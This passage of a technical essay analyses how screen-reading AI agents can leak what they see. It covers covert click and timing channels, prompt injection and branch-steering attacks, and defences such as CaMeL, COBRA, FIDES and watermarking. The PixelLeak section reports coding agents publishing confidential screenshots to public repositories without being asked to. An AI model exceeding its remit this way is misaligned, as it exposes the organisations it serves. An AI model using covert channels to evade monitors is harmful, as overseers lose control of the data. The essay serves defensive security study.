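- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which the program's owner has to receive. Even a bill with a restricted format could carry "a few bits or tens of bits" of the customer's data.
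- Covert channels are things that nobody intended to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the computer. Another program running at the same time can notice the slowdown.

A pixel-level agent can send out displayed information through storage, legitimate and covert channels. Its storage channels include files it saves to a shared folder and comments it leaves in an online document. Its legitimate channels include the text it types into forms and emails, the images it uploads and the web addresses it opens. Opening a page sends its address to the server hosting it, so an agent that only reads the web still sends information out. Its covert channels include the exact position of a click, the choice between two equally suitable links and the length of a pause.

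The agent's memory is a further risk. Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, because otherwise it could collect data from one caller and pass it to the program's owner when the owner called. An agent whose harness keeps notes between tasks could reveal one customer's details while working for another, even by accident. An operator can prevent this by starting a fresh session for each customer.

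### How many bits an action can carry

The most that one action can reveal depends on how many different actions an observer could tell apart. If there are *N* possibilities, the action carries at most log₂ *N* bits. For a task of *T* steps, the limit is

I(S; A) ≤ log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + … + log₂ N_T

where *I*(*S*; *A*) is again the average number of bits that the actions *A* reveal about the secret *S*, and Nₜ is the number of possibilities at step *t*. The limit holds even for an agent that has seen every secret on the machine, because it depends only on what the agent can do.

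A 1920 by 1080 screenshot with 24-bit colour holds about 49.8 million bits, but a secret shown in it can be small enough to encode in a single click. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits. The same screen offers about 2.07 million click positions, so one freely chosen click can carry up to about 21 bits, enough for the whole code.

| Action | Category | Most it can carry | Actions needed for a six-digit code | Actions needed for a 256-bit encryption key |
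|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading a full-screen image | Legitimate | 49.8 million bits | 1 | 1 |
| Sending a message of 300 characters | Legitimate | About 2,000 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Opening a web address with 100 freely chosen characters | Legitimate | About 600 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Clicking anywhere on the screen | Covert | 21 bits | 1 | 13 |
| Clicking one of 50 interface elements | Covert | 5.6 bits | 4 | 46 |
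| Pausing, if an observer can distinguish eight lengths | Covert | 3 bits | 7 | 86 |

These figures are upper bounds because they assume that the agent can choose any action, that an outsider observes each one exactly, and that both know how to interpret it. An agent doing real work has far less freedom. If it has to press a "Pay" button of 100 by 40 pixels, it can choose only the position within the button, which can carry at most 12 bits. If the harness moves every click to the centre of the nearest element, that position carries no information.

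The observer may also see very little. A website's scripts can record clicks on the site's own page, but not clicks in a spreadsheet on the user's computer. Agents sometimes miss the spot they aim for, which slows a covert channel but doesn't close it. Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, a program can send information reliably however small its effect on the system, as long as the effect isn't zero.

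The table also shows how much easier legitimate channels are to use. An agent that can send an email has little need to hide information in its clicks unless somebody checks the email.

### PixelLeak

AI agents have already openly published internal screenshots on a large scale. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, reported more than 13,000 internal images on the code-hosting site GitHub. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were in more than 900 repositories.

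The agents were coding agents, which write software and work largely through typed commands. They handled screenshots as attachments and didn't use them to operate a computer, so PixelLeak is evidence more about what agents do with images than about pixel-level agents. No attacker was involved. In each case Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to prove that a visual change to a program worked, and the colleagues reviewing the change needed before-and-after pictures.

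GitHub let people attach images to a review through its website, but its command-line tool could send only text. To show the pictures to the reviewers, the agents put them in a public repository, where anyone else could download them.

A developer at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. Other images showed a financial firm's internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

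Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, an open-source program that puts screenshots online for reviewers. In several of the large organisations, the agent rather than a developer found the program. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. They then uploaded over a thousand images and recordings, with written summaries of features weeks or months from release.

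Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Opus 5 model. The agent was asked to change the header colour of a Minesweeper game in a private repository and show the result. It reasoned that GitHub fetches images anonymously when it displays a review, so a picture stored in the private repository would appear broken. It also had to keep every file except the game's own page out of that repository. It concluded that it had to host the pictures elsewhere, and created a new public repository for them. In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent noted that the project was private but didn't mention that publishing the screenshots would reveal part of it.

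The companies' usual checks missed the images for two reasons. First, in 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, while security teams tend to watch the company's accounts. Second, the scanners that look for passwords and personal data "read text, not pixels", as Glow warned. Scanners could use OCR to read the images, but the redaction tests described earlier suggest they would still miss some secrets.

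All of these figures come from Glow, which sells security products and benefits from concern about such leaks. Markovic (2026) noted in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that Glow did not name the organisations. This makes the count hard to check. The count also can't show how often agents leak screenshots, because nobody knows how many they handled safely.

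The original obstacle had largely disappeared by the time Glow published. GitHub (2026) announced on 1 September that its command-line tool could now attach images and videos, and that coding agents could use this too. That gives agents a safer way to do the same job, but it doesn't remove images that are already public, and an agent with the old method saved as a skill may keep using it.

In Lampson's terms, the public repository was a storage channel. A monitor that checked click positions for hidden secrets would have missed these leaks. Stopping agents from creating public repositories would have prevented many of them, whatever the images contained.

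### Leaks through ordinary choices

An operator who blocks uploads and inspects all outgoing text still has to let the agent choose what to do next, and those choices can reveal information the agent has seen. If an assistant with access to a user's medical history opens a link about insulin and ignores one about asthma, whoever runs the website learns something about the user.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's actions reveal about its user, using four agents running on three models. The agents answered 500 questions from the Stack Exchange forums and took part in 378 turns of conversation involving 26 user profiles. While working, they came across links to a website the researchers controlled, which offered further links on different topics. The researchers recorded which of these each agent opened and tried to reconstruct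 the user's question and personal profile from those choices.

The researchers scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right facts and penalises false ones. The average was 0.89 for the concepts in the forum questions and 0.80 for facts about the users. When they replaced one agent's choices with random ones, the score for the forum questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so most of the information came from the choices.

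The agents had sent no sensitive text. Direct attempts to make them hand over secrets succeeded only 0.38% of the time. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions does little against the indirect method, because the user wants the agent to follow relevant links.

A choice between four links carries at most two bits. In a smaller test with four options, Liang and colleagues tried to identify what the agent was looking for. They succeeded 93.8% of the time using the link it chose and 58.6% of the time using a signal based on timing, counting only the trials that produced a signal. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time. Timing reveals less in practice because network delays vary.

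The researchers tested only agents that read web pages as text. A pixel-level agent that clicked the same links would send the same kinds of requests, so it would probably leak information in a similar way.

Four existing defences, including one that tracks sensitive data through the agent's system, lowered the F1 scores by at most 0.03. Liang and colleagues had more success by fetching every page linked from a site, whatever the user had asked, and letting the agent choose among local copies. This lowered the score for the forum questions to 0.39. The attacker still recovered nearly all the right concepts, but only 29% of the results were correct. This defence required about four times as many page requests.

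That defence would be hard to extend to everything a pixel-level agent does. Software can fetch ten pages to conceal which one matters, but an agent can't buy ten products or press both "Accept" and "Decline" to conceal a decision.

### When a small leak is too large

Security engineers usually describe a covert channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information over a long time. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, called a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

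An agent that clicks one of 50 elements every five seconds can send at most 1.1 bits per second, close to the level the guideline accepts. At that speed it could send a six-digit login code in four clicks, or about 20 seconds, and such codes typically last 30 seconds. At one bit every ten seconds, the code would take more than three minutes to send and would expire first. A 256-bit key would take about 43 minutes at that slower rate, but it would remain useful until somebody replaced it.

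Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed with a simple example why capacity can mislead when the secret is short. Suppose that a channel carries its first bit in one unit of time, its second in two, its third in four, and so on, with each bit taking twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1)

which approaches zero as *n* grows. The channel's capacity is therefore zero, yet a four-bit message arrives without error after 15 units. If the unit is a thousandth of a second, a 20-bit code takes about 17 minutes and a 40-bit message about 35 years.

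Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion", which limits how many bits may leak, how accurately and within what time. It suits agents because the right limits depend on the secret. A one-minute delay makes a stolen login code useless, but leaking even one bit of a medical test result may be too much.

### An agent is not a film copyist

These numbers weaken the comparison between agents and people who copy films. Someone copying a film needs most of it in watchable quality. A compressed film of one gigabyte contains eight billion bits and would take about 250 years to pass through a channel of one bit per second, so a limit that would make copying films pointless can still let an agent steal a password. A password usually doesn't work if one character is wrong, whereas a film copy can survive many small faults, but an agent may be able to send the password again, which takes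 little time because it is so short.

But an agent's operator can use the harness to record, change or refuse each command, a power no film studio had over a viewer. This seriously challenges the third step of the analog-hole argument, that the recording is free of the original controls. The organisations in PixelLeak could in principle have done this, but their agents were free to create public repositories from employees' personal accounts.

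Lampson's strictest rule for using this power is masking. The caller decides everything the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and the surrounding system enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson compared this to a purchase order, where the customer works out the bill in advance from the seller's published terms. For an agent that pays invoices, the company's accounting software could supply the amount and the recipient's account, and the harness could reject any other values.

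Lampson acknowledged that enforcement might take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as an alternative that would take fewer. Recent designs for agents follow that advice. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, releases outgoing requests in fixed time windows and pads outputs to standard sizes. For the most sensitive work, it restricts outputs to fixed templates. Its designers don't expect to eliminate the remaining channels, so they try to make them slow and easy to monitor.

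*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) explains that hidden leaks cannot be eliminated while an agent may communicate at all, because the agent can reveal one bit by sending or withholding a message. The paper's monitor therefore gives each destination a slowly refilling budget of suspicious bits, and delays or blocks further suspicious messages once the agent has used it up. In tests with fifteen methods of hiding data, the monitor stopped fourteen and could only limit the other, because blocking it completely would have ruined the images the agent sent. An attacker might know a method that was not tested, and the budget depends on the monitor's estimate of what a message could be hiding.

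Each of these restrictions also has drawbacks. Moskowitz and Kang point out that adding delay or noise can lower a channel's capacity but tends to make the system worse for its legitimate users. A fixed delay before every click lengthens the agent's task, and a fixed template may leave no room for an unusual complaint.

An agent is useful because its actions depend on what it reads, but this also means its actions can reveal what it has seen. If the harness determined every action in advance, the actions would reveal nothing, but an ordinary script could then do the job. When an agent replies to a customer's complaint, the reply has to reflect the complaint, which the customer already knows. The reply shouldn't depend on another customer's records, even if they were on the agent's screen a minute earlier.

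## Controlling where information may go after an agent has seen it

An agent must read a complaint to answer it, but the company can try to control where the contents go next. Information-flow control does this by labelling data and restricting where anything derived from it may go.

Controlling where information may go after an agent has seen it serves two aims. Confidentiality means that secrets reach only people with permission to read them. Integrity means that outsiders can't redirect the agent, for instance by prompt injection. A system can achieve one without the other. An agent that ignores every outsider may still paste a customer's address into the wrong email by mistake. If the software around the agent blocks the address from being sent, the agent can't leak it even when obeying an attacker.

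### Labels and noninterference

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the labels a mathematical structure. Write A → B if information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. When a program combines data labelled A with data labelled B, the result gets a label called their join, A ⊔ B. The join is the least restrictive label that both may flow to:

A → A ⊔ B and B → A ⊔ B

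if A → C and B → C, then A ⊔ B → C

A finite set of labels is a lattice if it has a lowest label and every two labels have a join, which is the lowest label at or above both. In Denning's example, a computer holds medical, financial and criminal records. A document that draws on the medical and financial ones may go only to places cleared for both.

Denning also distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies data, from implicit ones. If b starts at 1 and a program runs the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0", anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b. An agent creates an implicit flow if it presses "Escalate" only when a customer's record mentions a lawsuit, because the click reveals the lawsuit even though the agent copied nothing from the record.

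Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the goal by what an observer sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands that people give to a system, and let p_G(*w*) be the same sequence without the commands of a group *G*. The group doesn't interfere with an observer *u* if, for every *w*,

output(w, u) = output(p_G(w), u)

The output includes whatever the system displays on *u*'s screen. Later work usually compares two runs that differ only in their secret data and requires the observer to see the same thing in both. Noninterference would therefore guarantee that one customer's reply doesn't depend on another customer's record. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, changing the record must leave the probability of every possible reply from an agent unchanged.

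### The label of a screenshot

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels the data an AI agent handles. One kind of label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and the join of two such labels contains only the people on both lists. FIDES works with text from software tools, where every field can have its own label. A screenshot has no fields and no record of which app drew which pixels, so the safe label for the image is the join of the labels of everything visible in it.

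Suppose an agent is helping a support worker to answer a complaint, and three windows are on the screen.

| On the screen | Who may read it | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Help page about delivery times | Customer, support worker, payroll office | The company |
| The complaint | Customer, support worker | The customer |
| Chat notification about the worker's pay | Support worker, payroll office | The payroll office |
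| The whole screenshot | Support worker only | All of them |

The last row follows from the join:

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ = {support worker}

The agent can no longer reply to the customer, who isn't on the list, or to the payroll office. The whole image also counts as untrusted for integrity, because the customer could have written instructions into the complaint. A rule that refunds require trusted input would therefore block any refund.

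A private notification can restrict every later action in a task, even after it is closed. The next screenshot has a less restrictive label, but the model's working input still contains the earlier screenshot. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, explains that FIDES labels the planner's context by combining the labels of everything the planner has received. Denning described early systems with a similar rule, under which a program's label could rise but never fall.

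The reply to the customer probably has nothing to do with the worker's pay, but software can't reliably tell which parts of its input influenced a model's answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give each answer the combined label of all the input. They tested this approach on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that agents perform with text tools. Adding label checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o cut its success rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. The success rate on travel tasks barely fell, because their tools could run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked.

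A harness can avoid some of this by capturing only the complaint window, which the customer and the support worker may both read. This works where windows separate the data, but an inbox shows many people's messages in one window, and a customer database may display internal notes beside the complaint.

### Why some restricted information has to be released

Even with perfect cropping, the agent couldn't tell the customer whether the company will pay a refund. To decide, the agent has to consult internal notes that the customer may not read, so the decision carries the notes' label. Noninterference would forbid the answer because different notes could have led to a different answer.

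The company therefore needs declassification, the deliberate, authorised release of information from a restricted label to a less restricted one. For example, it could let the agent send only "approved" or "refused", which reveals at most one bit about the notes. FIDES supports such rules by recording what type of answer a model has given. A choice from a short list reveals only a few bits, while free text can reveal far more. Small releases add up, so the company needs to limit the number of answers as well as how much each can reveal.

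The company also has to decide who can trigger a release. A user who asks the agent to send a private report to an accountant has authorised the release, but the same instruction in the text of a complaint doesn't authorise it. Robust declassification separates these cases by allowing a release only when untrusted data can't have influenced the decision. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line system for agents, does this by requiring an action to satisfy either the integrity rule or the confidentiality rule. Requiring both would be safer, but it would block the user's own request to send the report.

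For an agent that looks at the whole screen, the integrity condition fails as soon as an outsider's text appears on it. Robust declassification then requires hiding that text from the model that makes the decisions.

### A planner that never sees the screen

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that makes decisions and one that reads untrusted content. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, implemented this design for agents with text tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) adapted it to screenshots.

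1. The planner, a language model, gets the user's request and a list of available functions. It gets no screenshot, either now or later.
2. The planner writes a complete program. Since it can't know what will be on the screen, it includes branches for the situations it expects, such as a login page or a cookie notice.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Where the program needs information from the screen, the interpreter sends a screenshot to a separate vision model with a narrow question, such as where the "Status" menu is.
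4. The vision model returns a description or a pair of coordinates. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planner.
5. At a branch, another isolated model compares the description with the condition that the planner expected, and answers true or false. The interpreter follows the matching branch.
6. The interpreter clicks or types as the program specifies and moves on to the next line.

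An instruction hidden in the complaint may fool the vision model, but the vision model can't add a step to the program. Only the planner sets which actions the agent can take, in what order and under what conditions, a property Foerster and colleagues call control-flow integrity.

CaMeL has to write a long program for each desktop task. These plans averaged 213 lines, 41 function calls and 40 branches, while its AgentDojo plans averaged 52 lines and about five calls. Roughly half of each desktop plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The planner also needed detailed instructions to observe the screen and verify its assumptions before acting. With these instructions, the system completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 without them.

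### How much performance remains

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. They tested it on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection in at most 15 steps, and used the same model for vision inside the protected system.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed, of 109 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 28.4% |
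| 2 | 46 | 42.2% |
| 3 | 57 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 62 | 56.9% |

The 57% figure includes every task that succeeded in at least one of five attempts. That is a reasonable measure of what the planner can do, but a user can't always retry, because a failed attempt may already have sent an email. The single-attempt figure of 28.4% is closer to what a user would experience.

The reported gain of up to 19% for smaller models should also be read with caution. UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 24.4% without protection and 29.0% with it, but the protected version had three attempts. On first attempts alone, the protected version scored about 22%. All three figures include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default.

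The planner's quality mattered much more than the vision model's. On a shared set of 60 tasks, three very different vision models scored within about three percentage points of each other. Newer planners might therefore do considerably better.

The design could also help with privacy. A commercial model could write the plan on its developer's servers while a small vision model runs on the user's machine. The developer would receive the request but no screenshots.

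### Branch steering

An attacker who can't add steps to a program may still influence which of its steps run. In a branch steering attack, false content on the screen misleads the vision model, and the model's answer makes the program take a harmful path that the planner had permitted for another purpose. For example, most browsing plans contain a step for closing cookie notices. If an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the agent may click on it and land on the attacker's website, even though the program ran exactly as written.

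Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. One compared the vision model's answer with the code behind the web page, and the other asked a second vision model to check the answer. Attacks got past both. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also stopped more legitimate steps.

It is hard to control where an agent sends information through a graphical interface because a click has no fixed meaning. The original CaMeL could inspect a command to send an email and refuse an unauthorised recipient, but software that receives only a click's coordinates can't determine whether the click will close a notice or transfer money. Foerster and colleagues left CaMeL's rules about data out of the computer-use version, which therefore guarantees control-flow integrity but not confidentiality.

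### Checking what a click does

A click in a browser usually causes a request to a website, and that request does have a clear meaning. In October, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduced COBRA, which checks these requests.

COBRA's planner also writes its program before seeing the screen. A second call to the trusted model then limits which websites each branch may contact, which operations it may perform and which values it may send. For instance, a branch that pays an invoice might allow a transfer only to the account the user named. While the agent works, a proxy (a program between the browser and the internet) checks each request against the current branch's limits. COBRA applies the same limits when the agent calls other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

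If the user's request lacks an important value, COBRA is supposed to ask for it rather than take it from the screen. It did so in 20 of 22 test cases. In a further test, COBRA completed ten of 11 such harmless tasks when the simulated user supplied the missing value, and none when the user told it to use the value on file. No attack succeeded in either case.

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark for branch steering with 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers and warehouse logistics. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks. The 74 attacks that could also run against other agents succeeded 87.8% of the time against the computer-use version of CaMeL and 90.5% against an ordinary agent. COBRA wrongly blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 harmless runs and kept 97% of performance on harmless tasks. When the researchers switched off the component that each attack was meant to test,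 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded, so COBRA's result was not simply due to weak attacks.

COBRA's inventors wrote that benchmark, so results on other people's tests are stronger evidence. In WASP, an existing benchmark of attacks on web agents, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded when COBRA could restrict only which websites the agent contacted. None succeeded once COBRA had a description of each site's operations. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of a comment the agent was allowed to post, and COBRA can't judge what a comment means.

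Protection still reduces what a given model can do. Zingrillo and colleagues measured this on 361 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each:

| Model | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

In the first row, the improvement coincides with the use of a much stronger model for planning. When the same model does everything, planning without the screen reduces the number of completed tasks by a quarter to two-fifths.

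COBRA's guarantee also depends on the planner's limits being right. They gave the correct decision in 28 of 30 cases, but blocked an authorised operation in one case and allowed an unauthorised operation in another. The proxy can't check an email program that doesn't send its messages as web requests, or a program that writes directly to a file. It also can't enforce a maximum price if the price appears only on the screen.

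COBRA mainly protects integrity, though it also helps confidentiality by blocking unapproved destinations. It doesn't track which data is secret, so if the support agent is allowed to reply to a customer, COBRA doesn't stop the reply from including another customer's record.

### Covering what outsiders wrote

CaMeL's vision model is also vulnerable because it locates buttons in screenshots that may contain an attacker's content. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking an agent to upvote a forum post. In four of five runs, hostile content on the page made the vision model return the position of a different post's downvote button. The program was correct and followed the correct branch, so this was not branch steering.

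Secure-CUA plans one action at a time. When a shopkeeper asks it to copy a customer's review into a product's "Description" field, software first covers the review and any advertisements with labelled placeholders. The planning model sees this covered screenshot and writes a short program for the next action. The program fixes what to ask about the covered regions and how the answers may be used. An isolated model then reads the review and returns its text without showing it to the planner. Another model finds the "Description" field in the covered screenshot, and the software types the review there.

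In symbols, let *oᵀ* be the trusted part of the screen and *oᵁ* the untrusted part. The agent's action must equal

a = f(oᵀ, g(oᵁ))

where the planner fixes both functions before any model reads *oᵁ*. The function *g* determines what the agent extracts from the untrusted part, and *f* determines what it may do with the result. Numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list can affect which action the program selects. Free text can only become text to type or part of the final answer. The review can therefore influence what the agent types but not where.

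The planner sees the trusted part of each new screen, so it can adapt when something unexpected happens. Choudhary and colleagues tested agents on 400 website tasks from the WebArena benchmark, with three models and five runs of each task. Secure-CUA completed 53.55%, an ordinary agent 55.12% and CaMeL's computer-use version 13.17%. Secure-CUA used about 10% more tokens (the pieces of text and images that models process) than the ordinary agent and took about three times as long.

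The evidence for Secure-CUA's security is a mathematical proof, since the 6,000 runs contained no attacks. The proof assumes that the software has covered everything an attacker controls. If it missed an advertisement, for example, the planner would read it. For these four websites, the researchers wrote rules by hand to decide which parts of a page to cover. A company could do the same for its own customer database, but an agent that visits arbitrary websites would need a reliable way to produce such rules automatically.

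Even a permitted use of outside text can be dangerous. If a program copies the account number from an invoice into a payment form, a forged invoice can still send the money to a thief. A limit like COBRA's, tied to an account the user named, would stop the payment.

Secure-CUA doesn't guarantee confidentiality, because it hides text written by outsiders, unlike the redaction methods described earlier, which hide private text. For example, a notification from the payroll office could be both trustworthy and private. Secure-CUA would show it to the planner, and its rules wouldn't stop the agent from repeating it to a customer.

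### Which systems protect secrets

FIDES protects secrets, but only against direct copying. The agent can store restricted data in a variable and pass it to a tool without its planner reading it. Before each tool call, FIDES checks that everyone who would receive the data has permission to read it. With these permission checks and the integrity checks, none of the prompt injections in AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without checks. FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, more than the ordinary agent completed under the same checks.

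Costa and colleagues call the guarantee explicit secrecy. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions or their timing. In the experiment described earlier, for example, a website's owner inferred users' private details from the links an agent opened. Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference as too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid the agent to do anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

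Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, showed that implicit flows can also leak secrets in CaMeL. Suppose a program starts with a variable set to "rich" and changes it only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The variable still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send it out. Denning had described the same flaw in 1976. CaMeL also retries failed programs through code that its labels don't cover. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

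Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that closes these gaps. Every value has a label, and a conversation with a model has the join of the labels of all the messages sent in it. If a secret would determine whether the program writes to a public conversation, the program stops. They gave a computer-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference that allows for the randomness of models.

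Their theorem permits one exception, since a secret may affect whether a program finishes. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible results under two different secrets, and let div be the probability that the program doesn't finish. Then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

where the sum runs over all visible results *q*. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time under either secret, the probability of any visible result can differ by at most two percentage points. If it always finishes, the probabilities are identical. A second theorem shows that treating untrusted data as trusted, which agents sometimes have to do, can't cause a leak of secrets.

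Even with the guarantee, an LLMbda agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 36 of 48 harmless runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed 32 without its data rules and 18 with them. Across three models, the LLMbda agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. But these tasks use text and a simulated bank, and the attacks mostly test integrity, so the evidence for confidentiality comes from the proof.

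| System | What it reads | Protection against outsiders | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for computer use | Screenshots and page code | They can't add actions, but can steer branches | None |
| COBRA | Screenshots | It also limits what each branch can do | It blocks unapproved destinations |
| Secure-CUA | Screenshots and accessibility trees | They can affect an action only in ways fixed beforehand | None |
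| FIDES | Text from tools | It blocks important actions that untrusted data influenced | It blocks direct copying to unauthorised readers |
| LLMbda | Text from tools | Outside data can't affect results labelled as trusted unless the program allows it | Secrets can't affect public results, except through whether the program finishes |

The systems that work from screenshots thus mainly protect integrity, while those with real confidentiality guarantees work from text. A version of FIDES that Foerster and colleagues ran on screenshots completed a third of 60 tasks on the first attempt and two-thirds within five, but used almost 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. They left out FIDES's data rules in this test too, so it didn't measure how well labels protect secrets on a screen.

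Labels must also stay with data that leaves the agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several CaMeL agents and found that one agent could pass an outsider's text to another as part of a request. The second agent treated the text as an instruction from its user. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. None succeeded when the agents sent untrusted data through a separate channel that preserved its label. Pixel-level agents can lose labels even when they aren't directly connected. If one agent types a private note into a shared document and another reads it from a screenshot, the second receives the words without the label.

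## Watermarks and planted markers that trace a leak

An information-flow label has no effect outside the software that checks it. Once a copy leaves that software, its owner can't stop it from spreading but may still be able to trace its source. A forensic watermark hidden in each recipient's copy lets the owner identify the leaker and cut off their access or take them to court, and fear of this may deter others. Unlike SDMI's marks and Cinavia, a forensic watermark doesn't need a detector in the player, so attackers have no detector to take apart or use to test whether they've removed the mark.

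Film studios mark screeners, the advance copies they send to people who vote on awards. In January 2004, marks in films that had appeared online led to the actor Carmine Caridi, a member of the academy that awards the Oscars. Caridi had passed the tapes to an acquaintance, who copied them. The academy expelled Caridi, and a court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000.

### From embedding to accusation

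Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, describe a way to mark films that suits both screeners and streaming:

1. The owner cuts the film into short segments and makes two versions of each, so similar that viewers can't tell them apart.
2. The owner gives every recipient a different code of zeros and ones and keeps the list secret.
3. Each recipient's copy contains the versions that match the code. If the code begins 0, 1, 1, the copy begins with the first version of segment one and the second versions of segments two and three.
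4. When a copy appears online, the owner compares each segment with both versions and reads the code back.
5. The owner looks up who received that code.

A streaming service can store two versions of each segment of a film and send each subscriber a different sequence, so it doesn't have to store a separate copy for everyone.

Twenty bits are enough to give a million recipients different codes. In 2007, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues wrote in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a typical watermarking system could reliably extract about seven bits per minute of video. Even at that rate, three minutes of film would identify a leaker who acted alone.

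### When recipients compare copies

Several recipients can hide the source of a leak by comparing their copies to find the segments that differ, which carry the marks. They can then build a new copy by choosing one of their versions of each marked segment. The new copy's code may match none of theirs or, worse, match an innocent person's.

Colluders who compare their copies can't spot a mark where all the copies agree, so they can change the code only at positions where their copies differ. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) call this the marking assumption in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*. The positions where the copies agree therefore still carry evidence, and the owner needs codes long enough to collect it.

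Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, found codes of about the shortest possible length, apart from a constant factor. For each position *i*, the owner secretly draws a probability pᵢ, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability. When a copy leaks, the owner scores every recipient at every position. In a version of the scheme that Škorić and others later improved, the scores are:

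| | The leaked copy has 1 | The leaked copy has 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient has 1 | +√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) | −√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) |
| The recipient has 0 | −√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) | +√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) |

Suppose only one recipient in ten has a 1 at some position, and the leaked copy has a 1 there. Each recipient with a 1 gains 3 points, and everyone else loses a third of a point. Sharing a rare value with the leaked copy is stronger evidence than sharing a common one. The owner adds up each recipient's points across all positions and accuses everyone whose total exceeds a threshold *Z*.

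A rough calculation shows why the code has to grow with the square of the number of colluders, *c*. An innocent recipient's score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 at each position. After *m* positions, the chance that it exceeds *Z* is therefore about e^(−Z²/2m). To keep this chance down to ε, the owner sets

Z = √(2m ln(1/ε))

For large groups, the colluders' combined score grows by at least about 2/π per position, whichever versions they choose, so their average score reaches 2m/(πc). At least one of them exceeds the threshold once 2m/(πc) is greater than *Z*, which means

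m > (π²/2) c² ln(1/ε) ≈ 4.93 c² ln(1/ε)

Tardos's own proof required a much longer code:

m = 100 c² ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For ten colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of accusing a given innocent person, the logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the code needs 100 × 100 × 14 = 140,000 bits. At seven bits per minute, that would take two weeks of continuous video.

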